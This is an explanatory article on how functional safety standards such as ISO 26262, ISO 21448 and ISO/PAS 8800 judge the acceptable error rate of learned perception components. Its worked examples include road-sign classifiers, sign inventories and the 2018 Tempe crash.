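# Judging whether a learned perception component is acceptable for its use under functional safety standards

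## What the standards regulate, and the terms needed to read them

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from electrical and electronic control systems that do not behave as they should. Its standards specify how makers of cars, trains and machines identify the dangerous things a system could do, judge how serious each one is, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Committees wrote most of them with rule-based software in mind. Many newer systems also contain learned components, which are pieces of software whose behaviour developers fitted to example data instead of writing it as rules. Many are perception components, which turn sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "stop sign ahead". Even a well-made learned perception component gives some wrong answers when every part works as built, so somebody has to judge whether its error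 rate is acceptable for its use.

Suppose a classifier identifies the type of road sign in an image correctly 95% of the time. A road agency runs it on survey footage to build a database of the signs along its roads. A carmaker connects the same classifier to a speed controller, which brakes when the classifier reports a stop sign. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for another sign, the agency gets a wrong database entry, which a clerk may correct months later, but the same mistake can send the car through a junction at full speed. To judge either use, an engineer has to know which mistakes make up the other 5% and the consequences of each.

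### What an accuracy of 95% measures

Developers train a classifier on a large set of hand-labelled images. A training program runs the classifier on these images, compares its answers with the labels, and gradually adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that fewer answers are wrong, without anyone writing down what a stop sign looks like. The developers then run the classifier on a test set, which is a set of images they kept out of the training, because a classifier can do well on its training images and badly on new ones. The 95% is a result on that test set, and it applies to the road only as far as road conditions resemble those in the test images. For example, a test set photographed in one summer is poor evidence of how well the classifier recognizes signs under snow.

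A confusion matrix is a table that breaks the result down by type of sign, with one row for each true type and one column for each type the classifier can report. Each cell counts the test images with that true type and reported type, so correct answers are on the diagonal. If thirty images of "no entry" signs are in the "stop" column, developers can see that the classifier mistakes "no entry" signs for "stop" signs.

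For a single type of sign, the matrix shrinks to four counts: stop signs found, stop signs missed (false negatives), stop signs reported where there are none (false alarms, or false positives), and other images correctly passed over. Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier got right. Recall is the share of real stop signs that it found, and precision is the share of its stop-sign reports that were true. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) names precision and recall as examples of what a statistical test of a vehicle's AI system can measure, each with a confidence interval.

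Suppose a test set of 1,000 images contains 50 stop signs. Three invented classifiers could then produce these results:

| Classifier | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correctly passed over | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% | 0% | none to compute |
| B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 925 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 900 | 95% | 100% | 50% |

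Classifier A never reports a stop sign, yet its accuracy is 95% because stop signs are rare in the test set. Classifier C finds every stop sign, but half of its reports are false. The agency could accept C, since a clerk can check the hundred reported images and delete the false ones, but a car that brakes for all hundred endangers the drivers behind it. Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, which is reasonable only where both do about the same damage.

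### Risk, and how ISO 26262 grades it

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, adopts the same definition (ISO, 2022). An error rate measures neither the probability nor the severity of harm, since even frequent errors add no risk if they never hurt anyone, and a rare error can add a great deal if it kills.

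Standards define harm differently. ISO 26262 counts only physical injury to people, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment and harm to animals (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). A wrong database entry that only sends a repair crew on a wasted trip is therefore not a risk as ISO 26262 defines it. Both ISO standards define safety as the absence of "unreasonable" risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that society's valid moral concepts make unacceptable in a given context. These definitions rely on a social judgement and give no number.

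To grade a hazard, engineers rate three things. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, expresses how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability, from C0 to C3, expresses how well the driver or other people on the road can still prevent the harm. A table in the standard turns each combination into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, or into QM, for "quality management", which means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough. This is the part of the table for the highest exposure, E4:

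| | C1, simple to control | C2, normally controllable | C3, hard or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, light to moderate injuries | QM | A | B |
| S2, severe injuries, survival probable | A | B | C |
| S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries | B | C | D |

Suppose a fault makes the speed controller brake hard on a fast road with another car close behind. The collision could kill, so severity is S3. Cars often follow each other closely on fast roads, so exposure is E4. The driver behind has perhaps a second to react, so controllability is C3, and the bottom right cell gives ASIL D. Now suppose the engineers have restricted the controller so that it can only ease off the accelerator. The same fault now slows the car gradually. Almost every driver behind will be able to avoid a collision (C1), and any collision will be light (S1). Exposure is still E4, so the top left cell gives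 QM. The drop of four levels comes entirely from limiting what the controller can do to the car. These ratings are illustrative, and a real analysis would have to justify each one.

The ASIL is assigned to a safety goal for the whole vehicle, such as "no hard braking without cause", and engineers pass it down to the components that could violate the goal. It determines how strictly they must specify, review and test those components. Koopman and Widen point to two weaknesses of the scheme for automated driving. Controllability becomes a doubtful category when there is no human driver. Manufacturers also usually assess hazards one at a time, with no explicit requirement to add up the remaining risks, so the total risk could be intolerable even if each individual risk is tolerable.

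### Faults, and functions that are hazardous without one

If a classifier without a fault reports a stop sign where there is none, it would cause the same hard braking as the fault in the example. ISO 26262 has no measures against this error because it deals with malfunctioning behaviour. The scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they perform when they work as designed. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO 21448 that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and that danger comes from deviations from it. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a brake pedal sensor, but not for a component that gets one image in twenty wrong even when it works as designed.

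ISO 21448 was written to fill this gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as built but is inadequately specified or not capable enough. In the standard, such a shortcoming is a functional insufficiency, and the specific circumstance in a driving scenario that activates it is a triggering condition. A broken camera cable or a programming error that discards the classifier's output falls under ISO 26262. If the camera, computer and program all work but the classifier still mislabels a snow-covered stop sign, ISO 21448 applies and the snow is the triggering condition. ISO gives a similar example in which an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes.

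The standard mentions machine learning by name. Its introduction lists causes of hazardous behaviour in fault-free systems, including the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and describes these as particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. An overview table also assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how a learned system with such insufficiencies may react unpredictably to events that are new to it, or respond differently to nearly identical inputs.

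The border between the two standards is not sharp. In functional safety, a systematic fault is one that lies in the design and can be removed only by changing the design. A classifier trained on too few snow-covered signs would seem to have such a fault. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they require different measures. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a misclassification has no such line to correct, so the developers have to collect other data, retrain, add a sensor or restrict the conditions in which the function may run.

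ISO 21448 applies to functions in series-production road vehicles that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand a situation. It applies especially to emergency interventions and to driving automation from Level 1, where the system assists with either steering or speed, to Level 5, where it drives everywhere. It does not cover cyberattacks, and it is not meant for systems that engineers already know well how to verify, such as airbags and stability control. The agency's database is also outside its scope, at least while no vehicle relies on the entries.

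The third document for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024, concerns the learned part itself. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers both insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour of AI, across development and deployment, including the quality and completeness of data. It adapts the other two standards to AI elements rather than replacing them. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and conventional parts, such as a program that crops the camera image before the classifier receives it. Their example, a learned estimator of an electric car's battery charge, needs only these two documents because it has no complex sensors. The sign classifier uses a camera, so a carmaker who lets it control speed has to apply all three.

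### Neighbouring standards, and what was in force in late 2026

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted, and it serves industries that have no standard of their own. It defines functional safety slightly differently, as the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a shutdown system on a press. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes how AI could form part of such protective systems. The report was needed because, according to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. UL 4600 covers the complete autonomous vehicle and calls for its developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

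Several of these documents are under revision, but no draft had replaced a published edition by late 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a new draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026, and is also revising the vocabulary in Part 1. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022. It replaced a preliminary 2019 version, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the period after release. Its successor is at a much earlier stage than the ISO 26262 draft. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* dates the start of study on a working draft to 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", a form that ISO uses for material not yet mature enough for a full standard.

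TR 5469 is only informative. A technical specification in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow it and set requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, the reason for the project is that industries have difficulty adopting AI while the general functional safety standards do not fully cover it. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's German project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer certifying a product cannot yet rely on either part.

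### No general accuracy figure

None of these documents sets an accuracy that a classifier must reach. The numerical targets in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 concern failures such as a chip burning out, not errors such as a misread sign. Under ISO 21448, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain, and a validation target, which is the test result that counts as showing that the product meets the criterion. The criterion may be a number or a qualitative rule. ISO's examples, such as "one accident per X km" or a test drive of "Y" hours, leave the figures for the developer to fill in.

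The documents written specifically for AI take the same approach. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving an AI system's safety requirements from what the function has to do, the safety requirements passed down from the vehicle design, the range of inputs the system will meet, the safety analyses, and the insufficiencies found in operation. All of these differ between products. Under TR 5469, developers select the relevant properties of an AI system case by case. UL 4600 goes furthest, because it defines "safe" by whatever level of risk the safety case establishes as acceptable. Koopman and Widen note that this gives the people who write the safety case a lot of latitude.

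## Deciding whether the use is safety-related: the asset inventory case

The standards leave the permitted error rate to the developer, who must first determine whether a wrong output can contribute to an injury. If it can, the developer needs an acceptance criterion and evidence that the component meets it. Otherwise, the developer can decide how many errors are tolerable on cost alone. An application's name is a poor guide to whether its errors can contribute to an injury. Road crews, safety engineers and sometimes vehicles act on the entries in an asset inventory, although the name suggests bookkeeping.

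### Following the output to whoever acts on it

An engineer can settle the matter in three steps:

1. List every person, program and organization that receives the output, including those who receive it through someone else.
2. For each of them, write down what they would do with each kind of wrong entry. In a sign inventory, an entry can be absent, describe a sign that does not exist, or give the wrong type, position or condition.
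3. Wherever a wrong entry could lead to harm, name the person or system that would notice the error, and check that they would notice it in time.

The use is safety-related if at least one path leads to harm and nothing dependable interrupts it. Here are the steps for the road agency's database, with four invented users of the data:

| User of the entry | Wrong entry and its effect | Who could catch it |
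|---|---|---|
| Clerk who orders replacement signs | Wrong type, so the crew brings the wrong sign | The crew, on arrival |
| Planner who sends crews to worn signs | Worn sign listed as good, so it stays up | A patrol or a member of the public, perhaps |
| Engineer who checks that curves have their warning signs | Entry for a sign that does not exist, so the curve passes the check | Whoever next visits the curve |
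| Mapping company that supplies speed limits to cars | Limit too high, so a car drives too fast | The driver or the car's camera, if either notices in time |

Only the clerk's error is harmless, because the crew stands in front of the pole and can see that the new sign does not match. The planner has only a list that shows the worn sign as good, so the planner could not find this error by reviewing the data.

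### What sign-inventory studies measured

Agencies traditionally build these inventories by hand. A car-mounted camera films the roads, and an operator later finds the signs in the footage and compares them with the existing database. *Automatic Recognition and Geolocation of Vertical Traffic Signs Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Domínguez, Morcillo and colleagues, 2022) reports that maintenance companies still do much of this work manually or semi-automatically, although automatic methods have become very accurate.

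One of the broadest tests of automation used photographs that a consulting company had taken for the inventory of Slovenian roads. In *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition*, Tabernik and Skočaj trained a detector to find and identify 200 categories of sign, whereas driver assistance systems need about 50. On 1,703 test images, their best version reached a mean average precision of 95.5%, which is not the same as 95.5% accuracy. To compute mean average precision, they rank the detections in each category by the detector's confidence, plot precision against recall as they accept more detections, take the area under the curve, and average the areas over the categories. A detection counts as correct if its box and the true box share at least half of the area they cover together.

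The number of missed signs is more useful to an agency. Even when the researchers accepted detections with a confidence as low as 0.01, the detector missed 3.5% of the signs, and a stricter threshold could only increase the misses. The abstract nevertheless describes error rates below 3% as sufficient for practical inventory work. Performance also varied widely between categories. The detector made no errors in 108 of the 200 categories, but it missed three of eleven roadworks signs and two of six railway crossing signs. These counts are too small to give reliable rates, but they show that the weak categories include signs that warn of serious danger. Most of the missed signs were small in the image, so a survey car would probably have found some of them in a later photograph taken closer up.

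The company took its photographs in daylight and mostly avoided rain, snow and fog. The researchers also left out categories with fewer than 20 usable examples and ignored signs less than 30 pixels across. Most of these restrictions are reasonable for an inventory, because the agency chooses when to send out the survey car and can drive a road again. A car that reads signs to control its speed cannot wait for better conditions or repeat the drive before it acts.

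Finding a sign and judging its condition are separate tasks. The University of Washington's *Automated Traffic Sign Recognition Using Computer Vision and Deep Learning* (report WA-RD 946.1, for the state's transportation department) describes a system that combines detection, tracking, condition assessment and inventory building. The system's condition classifier uses six features related to retroreflectivity, the property that makes a sign send headlight beams back towards the driver at night. It was 93.56% accurate overall, but this figure does not separate worn signs classified as good from good signs classified as worn. The first error leaves in place a sign that drivers may be unable to read at night, while the second leads to an inspection or an unnecessary replacement.

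A study for Utah's transportation department reports the two errors separately. Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati (2026), in *Benchmarking Computer Vision-Based Approaches to Derive Engineering-Oriented Condition from Existing UDOT Assets*, trained two detectors on highway images from a roof-mounted camera and tested them on four kinds of damage. These are the results of one of them, YOLO11, on the test set:

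| Damage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | 70% | 64% |
| Delamination (peeling of the sign's surface) | 94% | 53% |
| Missing letters or symbols | 17% | 25% |
| Broken sign | 0% | 0% |

Both detectors missed all the broken signs in the test set, but there were only three, so the last row is a poor estimate of the true rate. Missing letters often occurred together with peeling, and the detectors confused the two. Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati attribute the weak results mainly to the data: rare kinds of damage, vague boundaries between classes, and signs that appear small in highway images. Washington's 93.56% and Utah's figures come from different roads, definitions and measures, so they are not evidence that Washington's system is better. Utah's breakdown shows how unevenly a condition classifier can perform across types of damage.

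### What manual review can and cannot correct

Based on Utah's results, for every 100 delaminated signs in a mix like that of the test set, YOLO11 would report 94 correctly and add about 83 false reports. An inspector who looks at all 177 reports can delete the false ones, leaving only six delaminated signs missed. For every 100 signs with missing letters, the detector would report 17 correctly and add about 51 false reports. The inspector can delete those too, but would not see the 83 damaged signs that the detector missed.

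Reviewing reports therefore corrects false alarms but not misses. In a North Carolina trial of commercial survey vendors, *Assessment of Automated Sign Retroreflectivity Measurement* found that vendors had become much better at recording features such as a sign's official code and orientation once they had located the sign. Checking those records would not reveal missed signs, because a sign the vendor did not locate has no recorded code or orientation.

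To find misses, somebody has to look where the software reported nothing. An agency can compare the new survey with the previous inventory and examine the differences, or have a person check a random sample of the raw footage. If the person finds 400 signs in the sample and the software found 380 of them, the software missed about 5%, and the agency can decide whether that is acceptable for the signs that matter most. The check corrects only the entries in the sample, but the agency can use it to estimate how many errors remain in the rest. Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati recommend their detectors to support maintenance decisions, particularly for coarse screening of fading and delamination. That recommendation fits the results for delamination, where the detector misses little. Extending it to missing letters and stopping the manual inspections would be unsafe.

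### Inventory errors that leave road users in danger

Errors in an asset inventory can affect road safety through the decisions agencies base on it, even though inventories are usually called harmless because they don't cause crashes directly. *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Framework for Predicting Retroreflectivity of Road Signs* (2024) points out that worn signs raise the risk of accidents and may expose road agencies to liability. *Curve safety improvements using mobile device and automatic curve sign detection* describes an inventory used to find curves without the warning signs that the US manual on traffic signs requires. According to federal figures in that report, curves make up 5% of highway miles but have 25% of fatal crashes. If the software records a sign that is not there, the curve passes the check and the agency spends its safety budget elsewhere.

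Which error is dangerous depends on how the agency uses the survey. Suppose the database lists a stop sign that has since disappeared from a junction. If the software mistakes a red advertisement there for the sign, the survey matches the database and nobody investigates. If the software instead overlooks a stop sign that is still standing, the mismatch leads a clerk to check the footage or sends a crew on a wasted trip. False alarms can therefore hide missing signs when an agency updates an existing inventory. When it builds its first inventory, misses are the dangerous error, because the agency will not notice the later loss of a sign it never recorded.

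In each of these cases, a storm or a collision creates the danger by removing the sign, and the wrong inventory entry prolongs the sign's absence. It is therefore important to compare the software with current practice. Suppose inspectors survey a network every five years and notice every missing sign. A sign that disappears at a random moment is then missing for two and a half years, on average, before the agency learns of it. Suppose instead that a camera car passes every three months and the software recognizes 80% of the missing signs on each pass. The average wait for the next pass is one and a half months, and occasional failures add about three weeks, so the agency learns of the loss after a little over two months on average. Although the software is less reliable than the inspectors on any single pass, it leaves drivers exposed for a much shorter time.

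The calculation assumes that failures on successive passes are independent. Learned components often violate this assumption. If the software mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign on one pass, it will probably do so on the next, and the error can recur at the same junction for years. If an agency relied on such an average to end manual inspection, missing signs would be found sooner at most places but would go undetected indefinitely at a few. The agency could avoid this by keeping occasional human checks where a missing sign could cause a death, such as at stop-controlled junctions, railway crossings and sharp curves.

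The inventory therefore affects safety, but indirectly and slowly, and other people can intervene before harm occurs. An agency can manage these effects with sampling, field checks and priorities for critical signs. It does not need the methods a carmaker uses for a braking function, unless the entries reach a vehicle.

### How standards and law sort the uses

Some formal definitions of a safety-related use depend on something other than the possibility of harm. ISO 21448 defines its scope around the vehicle, so the agency's maintenance database falls outside it. However, the scope includes communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, if that communication can lead to safety hazards. The standard's introduction also includes maps and other information from the infrastructure in the evaluation if they can affect the safety of the intended functionality. A classifier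 can therefore contribute to a hazard that the carmaker has to analyse wherever it runs, even on an office server.

TR 5469, the ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety, sorts uses by their connection with a safety function, meaning a protective function of an electronic system, such as emergency braking. Its clause 6 distinguishes six usage levels. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations for road vehicles and do not come from the report:

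| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Classifier that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the system, but cannot make its decisions | Learned diagnostic that reports a dirty camera |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can then decide automatically | Learned tool that sets the braking thresholds |
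| B2 | Used only during development, with no such automatic decisions | Learned tool that sorts test footage for engineers |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Learned cruise control that follows too closely, so emergency braking has to intervene more often |
| D | Not part of the safety function and unable to affect it, because the two are sufficiently separated | Sign database with no connection to a vehicle |

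A Level D component can still lead to harm. The database in the last row cannot disturb an electronic safety function, but a wrong entry in it can leave a junction without a stop sign. The levels help an engineer decide how much functional safety work an AI component needs, but they cannot replace the list of users and consequences, which has to come first.

For machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) explains how to include machine learning in the risk assessment that ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, requires. It covers learned applications that act within specified limits and excludes safety systems with AI, such as safety-related sensors. Suppose a learned component adjusts how fast a saw feeds in timber. If a conventional limiter keeps the speed within a range that the designer has already assessed as safe, a bad choice wastes wood but creates no new hazard. Without the limiter,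 the designer has to assess what happens at every speed the component could choose. A learned component that stops the blade when a hand comes near is a safety sensor, so the report does not apply to it.

The EU's AI Act uses a broader test. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. A component can meet the second condition even if it was not designed for protection. For example, a sign classifier that sets a car's speed is there for convenience, but its failure could kill someone. Developers should check for later amendments before relying on this definition.

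The Act also matters for road agencies because its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. This suggests that an ordinary sign inventory is not a safety component, since it protects drivers only through the work of planners and crews. The argument weakens as an agency relies less on those people, for instance by letting the software close maintenance cases without human approval.

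### When an inventory becomes a map for vehicles

A classification made for one set of users can become wrong without any change to the software. Suppose the agency publishes its inventory as open data, a mapping company adds the speed-limit signs to its product, and a carmaker uses that product to set the speed of an assistance function. A wrong entry now reaches a vehicle within hours, and no clerk or repair crew handles it first. The agency may not know that the carmaker uses its data.

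Several properties that were acceptable in the inventory become weaknesses in the map:

- **Position.** A crew can find a sign from an approximate location. A car has to know which carriageway and direction the sign applies to. Domínguez and colleagues added laser scans to their camera images because images alone do not readily yield the position of a sign.
- **Coverage.** The Slovenian test set excluded rare categories. ISO gives an uncommon road sign that is absent from the specification as an example of an insufficiency of specification, because the vehicle cannot process such a sign correctly. An inventory that omits rare signs passes this gap on to every function that relies on it.
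- **Age.** A maintenance planner can work with a survey from last year. A car that relies on the survey will drive at last year's speed limit through this year's roadworks.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* contains a sample requirement on age.

The paper requires the vehicle to synchronize its map with a central server at least once every 24 hours. If no update arrives, the vehicle may not drive in full automation until it receives one or verifies the map against an offline data set. This requirement keeps the car's copy of the map identical to the server's but does not update the underlying survey, so a file from this morning can still contain a sign last photographed four years ago. A carmaker that uses such data needs the survey date of each entry as well as the date of the file.

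The carmaker also has to establish what happens when an entry is wrong. ISO 21448 uses the term single-point functional insufficiency for a weakness in one element that leads directly to hazardous behaviour. A multiple-point insufficiency does so only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. If the car adopts the mapped limit without checking it, the weakness in the map is single-point. If the car also reads the sign with its camera and chooses the lower limit when the two disagree, both sources have to give too high a limit for the car to drive too fast. This protection is weaker if the agency and the carmaker use the same classifier. A sign that was misclassified during the survey may be misclassified again from the passing car, and the map and camera would then agree on the wrong limit.

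An agency can reduce the chance of unnoticed reuse by publishing the intended uses, survey dates and measured error rates with the data. The carmaker remains responsible for its own analysis, because the agency considered only its own users when it decided that the data needed no safety process. Somebody has to repeat the three steps whenever the list of users changes.

### A QM rating does not rule out SOTIF hazards

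Development teams can also misclassify components inside the vehicle. They sometimes conclude that a component rated QM, the class below ASIL A, has no bearing on safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* argues against this with an example from hands-off driving, a Level 2 function that steers while the driver supervises.

The function in the example is allowed to operate only on motorways. A perception component checks whether the car is on one and, if so, the car offers the function to the driver. In the hazardous scenario, the car is on a similar road that runs close to a motorway. The component wrongly places the car on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The function then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and collides with a vehicle or another object.

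The functional safety analysis rated unintended activation as severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which gives QM in the ASIL table. The low exposure rating is decisive, because the same severity and controllability would give ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. The analysis also described the activation as not safety-relevant, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for switching the function on only where it is allowed.

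The SOTIF analysis of the same function also rated severity S2 and controllability C2, but it did not use exposure to dismiss the hazard. Because both ratings were above zero, it required an assessment of the residual risk, the risk that remains after the existing measures. The QM rating concerns faults, so it does not indicate how often a fault-free component will misjudge the road.

Holding the driver responsible does not take the hazard outside the scope of ISO 21448 either. The standard classes activating a system outside its permitted conditions as direct misuse by the driver, and it treats reasonably foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition. It is easy to foresee that a driver will accept a function the car has offered. The driver may also have no better information than the car about where the permitted road begins.

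The example is the paper's own illustration and contains no field data. Engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm wrote the paper, chose the ratings, and assumed that the first estimate of the residual risk exceeded the acceptance criterion. The paper is also inconsistent about when a residual-risk assessment is needed. Sometimes it requires both severity and controllability to be above zero, and sometimes only one of them, although the hands-off case meets both versions. The example shows that a hazard can be rated QM and still need SOTIF work, but not how many QM components are in this position.

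The engineers assumed the risk was too high, so they added a requirement to confirm the car's location with diverse sensing methods and derived more detailed requirements from it. One is that at least 99% of decisions about whether the car is on a permitted road must be correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours. The percentage means little unless it is clear what counts as a decision. Another requirement is that the component must compute its confidence at least five times per second. If each computation counts as a decision, five per second amounts to 180,000 decisions in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would then allow 1,800 false decisions, while the other limit allows one, so the 99% limit is redundant unless the two limits count different things.

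The same reasoning applies to the speed controller that can only ease off the accelerator. Its rating of S1 and C1 gave QM even at the highest exposure, but because neither value is zero, the classifier that triggers it still needs a SOTIF evaluation. The carmaker also has to decide how much risk from unnecessary slowing is acceptable.

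## Setting the risk that may remain: how ISO 21448 treats error and uncertainty

Once a developer knows that a wrong output can contribute to an injury, the next step under ISO 21448 is to set an acceptance criterion and a validation target. Both depend on the standard's model of how an error leads to harm.

### How an error becomes harm

The model is easiest to follow with the standard's example of emergency braking that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO leaves the circumstances of the mistake open, so the details in the right-hand column are illustrations:

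| Link in the chain | Meaning | Road-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Circumstance that starts the chain | Beyond a crest, a large sign appears at the height of a vehicle |
| Functional insufficiency | Gap in the specification or limit in performance | The perception component cannot reliably tell such a sign from the back of a lorry |
| Output insufficiency | Inadequate output of that component | It reports a vehicle ahead |
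| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole vehicle does | The car brakes hard on a clear road |
| Hazardous event | The hazard coincides with a situation in which it can cause harm | Another car is close behind |
| Harm | Injury to a person | The driver behind cannot stop in time, and the collision injures someone |

A triggering condition does not always lead to harm. If the road behind is empty, the car still behaves hazardously, but no hazardous event follows. If the driver behind reacts in time, the event ends without harm. A developer therefore has to distinguish how often the car meets the triggering condition from how often it is in a situation where sudden braking could hurt someone. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that developers who use the probability of such a situation to argue for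 a lower risk must account for its statistical dependence on the triggering condition. Suppose another car follows closely during 10% of all driving. If the misleading signs stand mostly before busy exits, the share could be 40% at the moments when the car brakes without cause. A calculation that uses 10% would then understate the risk by a factor of four.

Under this model, a classification error matters only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. If emergency braking treats lorries and buses alike, mistaking one for the other lowers the classifier's accuracy but does not affect safety. An error that is harmless alone still matters if it can cause hazardous behaviour together with an error in another element, as with the map and the camera. Failing to act can also be hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze,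 Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an automated car that does not increase its distance from a lorry ahead because it has difficulty seeing the ice on the lorry's roof.

Putze and colleagues also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency depend on the term. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as any potential source of harm. A developer still has to make this concrete, for example by stating how hard and how long a car may brake on a clear road before the braking counts as hazardous. ISO allows such physical limits as part of an acceptance criterion.

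### The Tempe crash of 2018

An object's class can matter even when the system has detected the object in good time. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is instructive because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both the software and the people around it. It doesn't show how well current perception components work, because it happened before ISO published the first edition of its SOTIF document, and Uber later changed the software extensively. ISO 21448 would not have applied to the test car in any case, because it covers series-production vehicles.

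According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was approaching at 45 mph (72 km/h) at night on a dry, lit road. Its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 110 metres away, and tracked her until the collision, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019), then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system could not correctly predict her path as the classification changed. Prediction often depends on the class because road users move differently. A vehicle usually continues along its lane, while a pedestrian may walk across it. The system did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, according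 to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). By then it was too late to brake safely and avoid the collision.

The NTSB's findings fit this chain, although it did not use the vocabulary of ISO 21448. The triggering condition was a pedestrian with a bicycle crossing where there was no crosswalk. Uber had not designed for pedestrians who cross at such places, which is an insufficiency of specification. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the wrong predicted path was the output insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour was the car driving on without braking.

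Other failures besides the perception error contributed to the death. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable and relied on the human operator to intervene. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking. The operator was looking towards her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

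ISO 21448 classes such inattention as indirect misuse because it makes the system's error harder to control but does not cause it. If the system cannot prevent foreseeable indirect misuse, or detect and mitigate it, the standard also counts that inability as a consequence of a functional insufficiency. A developer who accepts a perception error because the driver is expected to correct it therefore has to assess how often the driver will be watching.

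### Four principles for accepting risk

Under ISO 21448, a hazard needs an acceptance criterion if its severity and controllability are both above zero, as in the hands-off driving example. Exposure is not considered. Putze and colleagues criticize this filter because the standard does not explain in general why it is enough, and they consider it a step backwards from the ASIL table. The filter lets through both a hazard that causes an occasional bruise and one that kills, so the acceptance criterion has to reflect the difference.

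For a criterion without a probability, ISO gives the example of engineers who compare the sideways jolt from an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with that from a gust of wind. Drivers are known to cope with gusts, so the comparison helps set how strongly the function may steer. For criteria with a number, the standard lists four principles, among others:

| Principle | What it requires | What the developer needs to know |
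|---|---|---|
| GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good" | The new system is at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems | The risk of those systems |
| Positive risk balance | Fewer injuries and deaths than with state-of-the-art vehicles driven by people | The harm the system prevents and the harm it causes |
| ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable" | Every further risk reduction that is reasonably practicable | The effect and cost of possible further measures |
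| MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality" | No significant addition to the lowest death rate of any age group, usually that of older children | Mortality statistics for the population |

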